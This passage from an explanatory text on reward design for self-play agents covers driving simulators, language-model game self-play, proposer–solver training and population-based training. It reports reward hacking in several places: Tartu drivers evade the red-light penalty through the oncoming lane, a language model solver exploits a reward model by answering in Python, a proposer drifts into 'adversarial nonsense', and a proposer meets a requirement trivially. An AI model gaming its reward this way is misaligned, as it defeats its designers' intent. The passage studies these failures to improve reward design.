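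### A second attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They hope to use the driver in a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of the city's lanes. In each episode, they placed 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square, along with pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

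| Event or behaviour | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Coming within 1–3 metres of a waypoint | +0.25 | Fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Touching a red stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or turning harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
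| Keeping to a preferred position in the lane | Depends on the distance from it | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Facing along the lane | About −C per step for facing the wrong way | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving forward at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per step | Fixed |

A step lasts a tenth of a second. As in Gigaflow, each driver gets random weights and can see its own.

The collision penalty grows with speed, which gives a driver a reason to brake even when it can't avoid a crash. A driver with C = 1 loses 2.4 points if it crashes at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), but 1.4 if it brakes to 4 metres per second before the impact. Unlike Sophy's extra penalties, this one does not depend on fault, so a stationary car still loses C when another car hits it.

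Gigaflow adds the weight to the part of the penalty that depends on speed, so even the most reckless driver is penalized for a fast crash. Tartu's formula instead multiplies the whole penalty by the weight, so a driver with C = 0 receives no penalty for a crash, whatever the speed.

The random weights made some drivers more careless than others. Both drivers had collision weights below 0.1 in only 1% of pairs, but these pairs accounted for 8% of collisions. One such driver was often enough for a collision, since 49% of collisions involved at least one. If the weights are independent, only 19% of pairs include such a driver. Raising the off-road weight above 0.25, however, made little difference to how well drivers stayed on the road.

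### Which traffic rules the drivers learned

Sisask and colleagues tested their drivers in situations they constructed on the Tartu map, with all penalty weights at the maximum. In 128 tests, a car started in the wrong lane for a turn it had to make. It changed to the correct lane before turning in 127 of them, though for left turns only one to three seconds before.

No term explicitly rewards choosing the correct lane for a turn. The waypoints may have helped, because the program places them along legal routes and a driver must pass within three metres of each one. Turning from the wrong lane also risks a collision with a car going straight.

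In another 63 tests, a car on the main road and a car on a side road headed for the same junction or roundabout. Only the side road had a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rule. Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines from the drivers and repeated the tests. Who gave way changed in only one case, where the car on the side road began to yield once it could no longer see its stop line.

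The drivers had therefore learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. This works among copies of the same network, but a person on the main road expects the other car to wait. In CARLA, where the other cars were not copies, two of the 15 vehicle collisions happened because the trained driver didn't yield at a four-way stop.

With more training, self-play agents might learn to coordinate by using a stop line, because it distinguishes the two roads. But a rule that the car at the stop line goes first would work just as well when the agents drive only with each other, so more training alone does not ensure that they would learn the human rule that this car yields.

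Sisask and colleagues left out a stop-line penalty on purpose. Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and they didn't want the car to stop at every yield sign. CARLA does require cars to stop, so the drivers committed many violations there. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the driver had no other vehicle to consider. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but not at the line, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

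The drivers also treated pedestrians inconsistently. They stopped in 39% of 64 tests when a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the drivers stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Passing behind avoids a collision and takes little time, so it makes sense under the reward, but it may alarm the person crossing.

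### The way around the red light

Reward hacking means earning the written reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Sisask and colleagues found an example when they inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. In about 16% of them, the driver moved into the oncoming lane, went around the stop line and drove through the junction on red. The other 84% seemed to come from a difference in definitions, because the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the junction, but the training reward doesn't.

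This was possible because the training program penalizes a car for touching the red stop line, and the line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so a car in the oncoming lane doesn't touch it.

With these weights, the detour can reduce the car's reward only slightly. Suppose all weights are at their maximum and the car spends one second facing the wrong way in the oncoming lane. If we ignore the much smaller terms and assume the program measures the car's direction against that lane, the choices compare as follows.

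| Choice at the red light | Direct cost |
|---|---|
| Drive over the stop line | 1 |
| Go around it through the oncoming lane | About 0.25 |
| Wait | 0, but all later rewards come later |

The detour is worthwhile if waiting would lose more than 0.25 points. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a five-second wait would reduce later rewards worth 1 point to about 0.61. Because waiting would lose 0.39 points, going around the line would be better than waiting, but driving over it would not.

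Raising the red-light penalty wouldn't fix this. At a weight of 10, the penalty for driving over the line would be ten times as large, but the penalty for the detour would still be 0.25. The random weights may have made the problem worse. Half of the training drivers had a direction weight of at most 0.0025, so their penalty for a one-second detour was no more than about 0.025. All drivers share one network, so a habit that careless drivers learned could have spread to the careful ones.

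Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses. The program should probably check the light when the car enters. Otherwise, a car that enters on green and is still in the junction when the light changes would also be penalized, and it might learn to brake in the middle.

Gigaflow's drivers rarely ran red lights in CARLA, though their reward for traffic lights seems to have been very similar to the one Sisask and colleagues used. Sisask and colleagues don't know why the behavior differed. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's, and the one they inspected had trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It also scored much worse in CARLA, at 17 to 29 compared with Gigaflow's 92 to 99. More training might have made the detour rarer, but the detour would still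 have earned more reward in some situations.

### Writing more rules into the simulator

Designers can also include more traffic rules in the reward. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that penalises violations of the main driving rules. At a stop sign, a car has to stay below a certain speed for a randomly chosen time before it may cross the line. At a red light, the program checks the path that the car's body has swept since the last step, so it detects a fast car that crosses the line between two steps. This check alone wouldn't prevent the detour in Tartu if the line covered only one lane.

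Wu and colleagues also added scripted road users, including parked cars, jaywalkers and cars that follow fixed driving rules. These keep the trained drivers from relying on everyone else to behave as they do. Their driver, trained with random reward weights and no human driving data, scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8.

Some conventions are much harder to define than stopping at a stop sign. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded at a line. A car that slows down may be yielding, preparing to turn or reacting to something else. If people can recognise good conduct but can't define it, a designer may do better to learn it from recordings.

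### Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. To bring in human conventions, they first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. They then froze this network and used it as an anchor while a second network learned through self-play. The second network received a penalty of

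λ Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a)),

where τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the learner's probability, and the sum runs over all actions. They set λ to 0.075 throughout training.

Suppose the anchor brakes 80% of the time in some situation and drives on otherwise. If the learner does the same, the sum is zero. If it brakes only 20% of the time, the sum is 0.83, and if it brakes 1% of the time, 3.19. The penalty therefore rises steeply when the learner almost rules out something people usually do. Like the auxiliary loss that Kong and colleagues used in Connect Four, the penalty is part of the training loss and doesn't change the return.

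Cornelisse and colleagues tested the drivers in 10,000 recorded situations not used for training. The trained network controlled one car, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Self-play with 3 hours | Imitation of 52 days of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the driver's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
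| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Reaching the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds and made the remaining ones less severe. With the anchor, 2.0% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without it. But the anchored driver left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. Using only ten minutes of data lowered the success rate to 94.1%.

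The anchor also made the agents keep larger gaps, cut in less and often wait for others to pass. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish an episode, while agents without the anchor took 3.8 because they rushed to collect their reward. The slower driving is part of what makes the anchored agents more like people, though a designer who measured only the time to the goal would count it as a loss.

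The recorded road users can't react, so a trained driver may do better or worse among real people. At-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in a separate set of 200 especially difficult situations. Cornelisse and colleagues also compared the anchor with a very sparse reward, not with a detailed one like Gigaflow's. Their results show that human data can improve conduct without extra reward terms, but not that it works better than well-chosen terms.

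### A larger model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger anchor, a model trained on the full Waymo dataset to predict traffic. The model takes the whole scene as input and gives a probability for every action of every road user. The learner observes only its own surroundings and receives a penalty when its action probabilities differ from the model's.

Chang and colleagues measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated and recorded traffic on features such as speed, distance to others and position on the road. Plain self-play scored 0.710, anchored self-play 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. The anchored drivers were also closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 4.1 metres, compared with 12.7 for plain self-play.

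They also tried rewarding the agents for each action to which the model assigned a high probability. In their ablation, adding this reward to the ordinary reward for reaching a goal did not improve realism, but adding the penalty on the whole distribution did. A reward for likely actions encourages a driver always to choose the most common one, whereas the penalty preserves more of the variety in what people do in the same situation.

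With the anchor in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching a goal without making the traffic less realistic. This reward had encouraged drivers to accelerate unnaturally. The anchor didn't need to be very good. A small anchor model that scored only 0.636 on the benchmark still produced drivers that scored 0.732.

The benchmark can penalise reasonable driving because it compares simulated cars with recordings. Chang and colleagues show a case where the recorded car turned into a parking lot and the simulated one lost points for driving straight on, though both choices were reasonable. If sensor noise creates a false collision in a recording, a driver can even score higher by repeating it. A high realism score is therefore not enough to show that a driver is safe.

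### The cost of each approach

| Approach | Human driving data | Reported training | Main work for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | None | About 1,900 GPU-hours | Choosing reward terms and weight ranges |
| TerraZero | None | 16 GPUs, for an unstated time | Programming traffic rules and scripted road users |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 30 minutes | 15 hours on one consumer GPU | Converting recordings into actions and training an anchor |
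| Chang and colleagues | A model trained on the full Waymo dataset | 24–48 hours on one GPU | Obtaining the model and matching its action format |

The training times don't fairly compare efficiency, because the projects used different simulators and trained for different purposes. Chang and colleagues' figure also excludes training the large model. But the drivers need that model only during training, and once trained they ran about ten times faster than imitation models.

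Written rules are easy to change. If a city replaces a stop sign with a yield sign, the designer can edit the map, whereas an anchor would need recordings from places with the new sign. But any written rule can have a gap, like the one beside the stop line in Tartu. An anchor doesn't have this kind of gap, but it reproduces people's bad habits and offers little guidance in situations the recordings don't cover.

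An anchor also can't teach learners to respond to things they can't see. According to Wu and colleagues, the standard versions of the simulators used in the two anchoring studies don't model traffic signals. The studies are therefore evidence that learners can pick up spacing, pace and consideration for others from human data, but not that they can learn to stop at red lights from it. A rule with a visible trigger, such as a red light, is a good candidate for a written penalty, while yielding may be easier to learn from people. Sisask and colleagues suggest using both for Tartu, with better reward terms for traffic lights and crosswalks, and human data for yielding at stop lines.

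## Added reward terms when language models compete

The anchored drivers needed recordings of people to pick up human habits, but a language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing before it plays its first game. Designers therefore rarely have to reward it for basic skills, as they rewarded the humanoids for standing. Instead, they add reward terms because a program has to be able to read the model's moves, and because some contests have no rule for deciding the winner.

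### How language models play each other

In a text game, a program describes the position in words. The model writes its reasoning and then a move in a set format. The program carries out the move and describes the new position to the other player. One network usually plays both sides, with its assigned side given in the prompt. Each action is a whole reply, which can run to thousands of tokens (word fragments). After the game, training makes the winner's replies more likely and the loser's less likely.

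In the other common form, a proposer (called a challenger in some papers) sets a task and a solver tries to complete it. The solver can simply be rewarded for a correct answer. It is less obvious what the proposer should be rewarded for, and several of the designs below differ mainly in this choice.

### Winning and losing alone in three text games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a resource-trading negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one of three cards and may bet on it. They gave a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They list no added term for legal moves, correct format or short replies, and they switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model.

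One experiment tested whether practice at games would help a language model with other problems. Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters, trained for 400 steps, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Its average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and three runs with different seeds gave similar results. Copies trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model averaged 39.6%.

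The game reward may also have taught the model to reply in the right format. Before training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although a game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five. Many probably ended with a reply that the program couldn't use. By the end of training, the average was 9.6 moves. If an unusable reply counted as a loss, a separate format penalty would have been unnecessary.

### A collapse that needed no new reward

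In one version of this training, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it replied with little more than the word "bet". Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

A designer might respond with a bonus for longer reasoning, which the model could earn by padding its replies. Liu and colleagues instead changed the learning rule. The algorithm judges each result against a baseline, a running average of past returns, and they gave each role in each game a baseline of its own:

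advantage = return − average return for this role in this game.

Late in training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games and the second 37.6%, so their average returns, ignoring draws, were about 0.25 and −0.25. If each player's average return is subtracted as a separate baseline, a win counts as 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second, who wins less often. With a shared baseline of zero, a win counts as 1 for either player. The updates then tend to reinforce what the first player wrote and discourage what the second player wrote, regardless of quality. These effects cancel out over enough games, but they add noise to a single batch, and the model's updates became erratic before it collapsed.

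A baseline of this kind doesn't depend on the action, so it changes how noisy learning is without changing which policy earns the most reward. A bonus for length might also keep the reasoning from disappearing, but it would change the objective, so designers would have to weigh it against winning.

### Paying for valid and concise replies

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, also trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters, but they added terms to the game reward.

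| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning or losing tic-tac-toe | +2 or −2 |
| Kuhn poker | Chips won or lost, at most 2 |
| Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game | +1 to both players for each card played correctly, at most 4 |
| Valid reply | +0.05 |
| Invalid reply | −10, and the game ends |
| Length of reply | Up to 0.5 per turn |

The penalty for an invalid reply is −10, five times as large as a loss, so a losing player can't gain by ending the game with one. *EpiAgent* (2026) uses a smaller penalty of 3, which is still more than the 2 chips at stake in standard Kuhn poker. Large penalties can dominate early training, though. If a tic-tac-toe player ends 5% of its games with an invalid reply and otherwise wins and loses equally often, the penalty accounts for more than half of the variation in its returns, so much of what it learns at first is how to format a move.

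The small bonus for valid moves resembles the table tennis players' bonus for legal returns. Five valid moves earn 0.25, compared with 2 for a win, and a player has to make valid moves to win anyway.

The length term is more troublesome. For a reply of length l, Yuan and colleagues give it as

0.5 × max(0, 1 − (l − 11) / (2048 − 11)).

*MARSHAL* calls this a penalty for long replies, but the printed formula gives a bonus for short ones. A reply of length 11 earns 0.5, one of length 1,000 earns about 0.26, and one of 2,048 or more earns nothing. A tic-tac-toe player who makes five very short moves could collect 2.5 points for brevity, more than it gets for winning. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) prints the same formula with min in place of max. That version gives no reward or penalty up to a length of 2,048 and deducts about 0.23 at a length of 3,000, which fits the description better. The models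 in *MARSHAL* still wrote out their reasoning after training, so the printed formula may be a misprint. Anyone reusing the term may want to check the sign in the code.

Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained on all three games improved by up to 28.7% in games it had not practised. When several copies of it debated the answers to reasoning benchmarks, they averaged 76.0%, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The main ablations don't remove the format or length terms, so these results don't show whether either term was needed.

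They did test the learning rule, by comparing separate baselines for the two roles with a shared one. With separate baselines, a model trained only on Kuhn poker scored 63.9 as first player and 62.1 as second in Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game it had never played. With a shared baseline, the scores fell to 35.7 and 21.5. In Mini Hanabi, where the two players have similar returns, sharing a baseline lowered the score of a model trained on that game only from 55.6 to 52.5. These results support the explanation for the collapse in *SPIRAL*: separate baselines matter most when one role is easier than the other.

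### What to pay a proposer

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves programming puzzles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, an input that produces it, or the program itself from examples. The computer rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

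In a zero-sum game, the proposer would do best by setting puzzles that nobody can solve. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues had the solver try each puzzle several times and set the proposer's reward to 1 minus the share of correct answers, or 0 if the answers were all right or all wrong. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a smooth curve that peaks when half the answers are right. The table compares these rewards with a zero-sum one for a task the solver attempts eight times.

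| Correct answers | Zero-sum reward | *Absolute Zero* | *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 of 8 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 of 8 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 8 of 8 | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but it is highest for a puzzle that the solver gets right only once. The proposer can't aim for exactly one success, because it runs the risk of none. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's expected reward with eight attempts is

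(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest at p ≈ 26%. More attempts would push the best puzzle towards even lower success rates, while the peak in *SPICE* stays at 50%.

These rewards are the proposer's only game reward, so they aren't shaping terms in the usual sense. The added terms in *Absolute Zero* concern format. A wrong but well-formed answer earns −0.5 and a malformed one −1, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The proposer also gets −1 for a puzzle that fails the checks. The −0.5 matters only while some answers are still malformed. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for each combination of role and puzzle type, then divides by the standard deviation. Once every answer is well formed, only two rewards remain, and this rescaling gives the same advantages whether a wrong answer is worth −0.5 or 0.

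Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained with human-made problems. Zhao and colleagues ran their ablations on the ordinary version of the same model, whose average rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward, the average reached 45.4, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on rewarding the proposer. They did not report ablations of the format penalties or compare other curves for the proposer's reward.

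They also tried rewarding the proposer for complex programs, for programs unlike earlier ones, and for unusual inputs and outputs. None of these rewards made a significant difference. They also tried to raise the difficulty by requiring new programs to use old ones as components, but the proposer often met this requirement by writing a program that simply returned the old program's result.

One correction significantly reduced performance. Comments in the programs sometimes explained what the code did, so Zhao and colleagues removed them to make the puzzles harder. They suggest that the comments had been hints that made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable.

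An experiment with a very small model gives better evidence that the form of a proposer's reward matters. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes training material for a network with a million parameters, and the generator's reward is an estimate of how much each piece helps the network learn. Reversing the sign of this reward produced a network that did worse than one with random weights. Rewarding the generator for the measured drop in the network's error also worked less well than using the estimate.

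### When the challenges turned into nonsense

A computer can check an answer to a Python puzzle but not a reply to a request for advice. Kuba, Gu and colleagues studied such open-ended requests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). A reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored each reply. The solver's reward was this score, and the proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, which made the game zero-sum.

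The proposer can win this game with a request that no reply could satisfy, including a meaningless one. Kuba and colleagues penalised both roles for straying from the original model, as the anchor did for the drivers, and considered this crucial for keeping the requests meaningful. In some experiments, play still eventually turned into what they call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also learned to exploit a weakness in one reward model by answering most requests in Python, even when code was clearly no help.

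They responded by adding a quality score. The original model reads each request and reply and awards up to seven points, one for each criterion met. Two criteria apply to the request (for example, whether it is clear and specific) and five apply to the reply. The solver receives the points for its reply, and the proposer receives the average over all replies to its request. A nonsensical request that lowers the proposer's quality score by five points now benefits the proposer only if it lowers the solver's other score by more than five.

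Because both players gain from a high quality score, the game is no longer zero-sum, which can weaken the proposer's incentive to set hard tasks. The proposer's reward falls when the reward model gives the reply a high score and rises when the quality score is high. If the two scores measured the same thing on the same scale, they would cancel out, and the proposer would have no incentive to choose one request over another. In practice, the proposer still set hard tasks. After 1,000 iterations, one request was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, and the solver's reply began by questioning whether this was possible.

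Kuba and colleagues compared versions with and without the quality score on AlpacaEval, where another model picks the better of two replies to each of 805 requests. The table shows how often each version beat the original model. Ties count separately, so two equal models would each win about a third of the time.

| Starting point | Before self-play | Zero-sum self-play | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
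| Original model | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on an existing set of requests | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

When training started from the original model, adding the quality score made almost no difference. When it started from the stronger model, zero-sum self-play made the model slightly worse without the quality score and better with it. With 805 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so even the 3.1-point difference between self-play with and without the score could be due to chance. The gain over the stronger model was about 18 wins, and about 14 of them came from Vicuna, a group of 80 mostly conversational requests. Results on another group, Koala, got worse, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to the orderly style of the proposer's requests.

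The ablation doesn't directly test whether the quality score stops the model from answering in Python. Kuba and colleagues saw that behaviour with a reward model from OpenAssistant, but ran the reported comparisons with Skywork, which they found much more reliable. They write that the quality score let self-play continue more or less indefinitely, but a better reward model might have prevented some of the same problems without any added term.

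### What carries over from board games and simulated bodies

Language models also benefit from training against an opponent that improves. *SPIRAL* compared self-play in Kuhn poker with training against fixed language models. Self-play brought the benchmark average to 43.4%, while training against a Gemini model left it at 33.4%, slightly below where it began. The model trained against Gemini had learned to beat that opponent and little else, with its win rate rising from 0% to 62.5%. In *MARSHAL*, training against a fixed opponent produced a model that was better at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four, which it had not practised.

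The success of the win-or-loss reward is weaker evidence that sparse rewards work in general. These games last about ten moves, and the model can already read the rules and reason about them. Pretraining gives it a competent starting policy, much as imitating human games did for AlphaStar. A text game with thousands of moves could still have the credit-assignment problem that OpenAI faced in Dota 2.

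A proposer that asks for the impossible is like a hider in hide-and-seek that runs away forever. Both win, but they leave the other side with nothing to learn. Designers can respond by changing the reward or the environment, and *SPICE* does both. It rewards the proposer for questions of middling difficulty and gives it a document that the solver can't see, from which it must take both the question and the answer. *SPICE* argues that without such a source, the model's factual errors build up and its questions become repetitive, because both roles know the same things. Training with documents raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8% to 44.9%. The proposer's questions also became harder during training, with a fixed solver's accuracy on them falling from 55% to 35%.

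In simulated wrestling, the simulator could detect who had fallen. A reward model can be wrong about which reply is better, and both players can learn to exploit its errors. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them through length, formatting or tone. All the judges became harder to mislead when they had a rubric, a list of specific criteria. The seven-point score that Kuba and colleagues used is also a rubric, but its last point is for a form and style that the user would probably like, and a solver may be able to earn that point without giving a better answer.

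## Setting the weights by hand, by search or by learning

After choosing the reward terms, designers have to give each one a weight. They can't choose the weights one at a time, because an agent's behaviour depends on how the terms compare. In OpenAI's Dota 2 reward, for example, the −0.6 for a kill made sense only because the agent was also rewarded for the gold that a kill brings. Trying every combination is also impractical. With 13 terms and five candidate values for each, there are about 1.2 billion combinations, and testing one can take a whole training run. In self-play, the best weights may also change as the opponents improve.

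### One weight in a fighting game

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes FightLadder, a platform on which agents learn five fighting games, including Street Fighter II. Each fighter has a number of hit points and loses some with every blow it takes. Standard algorithms learned little from a reward for winning alone, so Ding used this reward at each step:

α [λ × (hit points the opponent lost) − (hit points the agent lost) + bonus].

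The bonus at the end is positive for a win and negative for a loss. The factor α only sets the overall scale, and the weight λ sets how aggressive the agent is. At λ = 3, an agent gains from any exchange in which it loses less than three times the hit points its opponent loses. Ding chose λ = 3 for three of the games and λ = 1 for the other two, based on what worked in practice.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each fighter has 100 hit points, and an agent can learn either of two styles. The averages leave out the bonus and any discounting.

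| Style | Matches won | Damage dealt and taken in a win | Damage dealt and taken in a loss | Average reward, λ = 1 | Average reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 50% | 100 and 90 | 90 and 100 | 0 | 190 |
| Careful | 60% | 100 and 20 | 20 and 100 | 16 | 152 |

At λ = 3, the reckless style earns more although it wins less often. For the careful style to earn more, the bonus for a win and the equal penalty for a loss would each have to exceed 190 points. Ding argues that the dense reward agrees with the win rate because the better of two policies earns more when they play each other. That is true in this example, where the winner of every match earns more than the loser. But an agent in training compares its own possible styles, and the style that earns the most may not win most often.

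Any λ other than 1 also stops the damage terms from being zero-sum. If both fighters lose 10 hit points at λ = 3, each receives a reward of 20, so both benefit from trading blows. When λ is below 1, both lose reward from an equal exchange and may prefer to keep their distance. A high λ could still be useful early in training, because agents learn little about fighting if they stay apart, and a designer might lower it later.

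### How population-based training works

Population-based training adjusts the weights as agents train, without a designer's intervention. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind used it to train agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent, who then drops the flag and returns to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

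1. Thirty agents start with different networks, reward weights and learning settings.
2. They play in mixed teams, usually with and against agents of similar skill. Each agent learns to maximise its own weighted reward.
3. The program updates every agent's Elo rating after its matches. The rating depends only on results, not on the rewards that the agents collected.
4. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another one chosen at random. If the agent's rating is sufficiently lower, it copies the stronger agent's network, reward weights and settings.
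5. Each copied weight has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then trains for at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

An agent with a large weight for picking up flags may collect a lot of reward without winning, so its rating falls behind and it eventually copies another agent's weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves each agent's play under its current reward, while the copying favours rewards that lead to wins. This takes far less training than starting a separate run for every set of weights, because the agents keep their skills when the weights change.

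Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that the copying is also greedy. It favours weights that produce wins soon, so it can overwrite an agent that would have become stronger later. The two late starters in Generals.io might have been overwritten in such a population.

### Evolved rewards in capture the flag

The agents' rewards covered 13 events for which the game records points. The table shows Quake's default points for each event and whether it could raise or lower an evolved reward.

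| Event | Quake's points | Evolved weight |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | Positive |
| Teammate capturing the flag | 5 | Positive |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 | Positive |
| Picking up the flag, returning one's own flag, or tagging an opponent without the flag | 1 each | Positive |
| Teammate picking up or returning a flag | 0 | Positive |
| Being tagged, with or without the flag | 0 | Negative |
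| Opponents picking up, returning or capturing a flag | 0 | Negative |

The initial weights were between 0.1 and 10 in size. Changing a weight by 20% can't reverse its sign, so the designers had already decided which events were good and which were bad, and evolution could only adjust how much each one mattered.

Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents also defended their base more. Quake's default points include no penalty for an opposing capture, so a team that uses them has less reason to defend.

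Jaderberg and colleagues compared their full agent with simpler ones. An agent trained through self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing. One that received Quake's default points improved but levelled off below strong human players. The full agent surpassed strong human players, and a pair of full agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

The failure of the win-or-loss reward is weaker evidence for shaping than it seems, because the agents acted 15 times per second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a win 30 seconds away was discounted to about 1% of its value. For most of a five-minute game, the final result had practically no effect on the return.

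The full agent also had a more elaborate network, with one part that updated quickly and another slowly. A test called fetch separates the contributions better. In it, two copies of an agent trained on capture the flag collect flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population-based training with Quake's points | 14 |
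| The same, but with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, plus the two-speed network | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so evolving it added 9 flags. The new network added 14 more. Fetch has no opponents, so it tests finding and carrying flags but not the evolved weights for tagging and defending.

### Separate discounts in simulated football

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used population-based training to teach agents with simple simulated bodies to play two-a-side football. A match lasts up to 45 seconds and ends with the first goal. The reward had terms for scoring, conceding, a player's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. In a population of 32, an agent could copy another if its expected win rate against that agent was below 47%.

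In one version, Liu and colleagues gave each term its own discount factor and its own value estimate. With a weight α_j and discount factor γ_j for each term j, the return is

Σ_j α_j (r_{j,0} + γ_j r_{j,1} + γ_j² r_{j,2} + …).

Comparing discount factors of 0.999 and 0.9 shows why this can help. The players act 20 times per second, so a goal ten seconds away is 200 steps away. The reward for scoring it keeps 82% of its value at 0.999 and practically none at 0.9, so this reward needs the higher factor. But a term that gives 1 point per step for a full match is worth 594 points at 0.999 and only 10 at 0.9. If all terms share the higher factor, running towards the ball can become far too valuable. Lowering the discount factor for the running term alone keeps its immediate reward but removes most of its long-term value.

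The population developed a similar arrangement. Its discount factors rose for goals and for moving the ball towards the goal, while the reward for running towards the ball soon became short-term and lost relative weight. The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero and then rose again towards the end of training, as the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. A fixed penalty is unlikely to have suited both stages. The players at first crowded around the ball but later spread out and made more long passes, although no term rewarded passing.

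A weight that changes during training isn't necessarily important, because an agent copies many settings at once and useless ones can spread along with useful ones. When Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three seeds, some learning settings changed in much the same way each time, which suggests that they mattered. A designer can run the same check on reward weights.

Agents with separate discount factors also learned faster, taking 15 billion steps to reach an average lead of 0.2 goals against three fixed test teams, compared with 35 billion for agents with a shared factor. The agents with a shared factor eventually did better against those teams, but the agents with separate factors had the highest Elo rating in a tournament among the trained populations. All the shaped agents in these comparisons had evolving weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well fixed weights would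 have worked.

### Learning the whole reward from a ranking

*ARMS*, whose condition for preserving equilibria came up earlier, replaces the reward with a trained network instead of adjusting a few weights. The network gives a reward for each action based on what the agent observes. The program stores short segments of play, picks pairs of them and checks which earned more of the original, sparse reward. If the network's rewards for the two segments add up to R₁ and R₂, it gives the first a probability of

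e^{R₁} / (e^{R₁} + e^{R₂})

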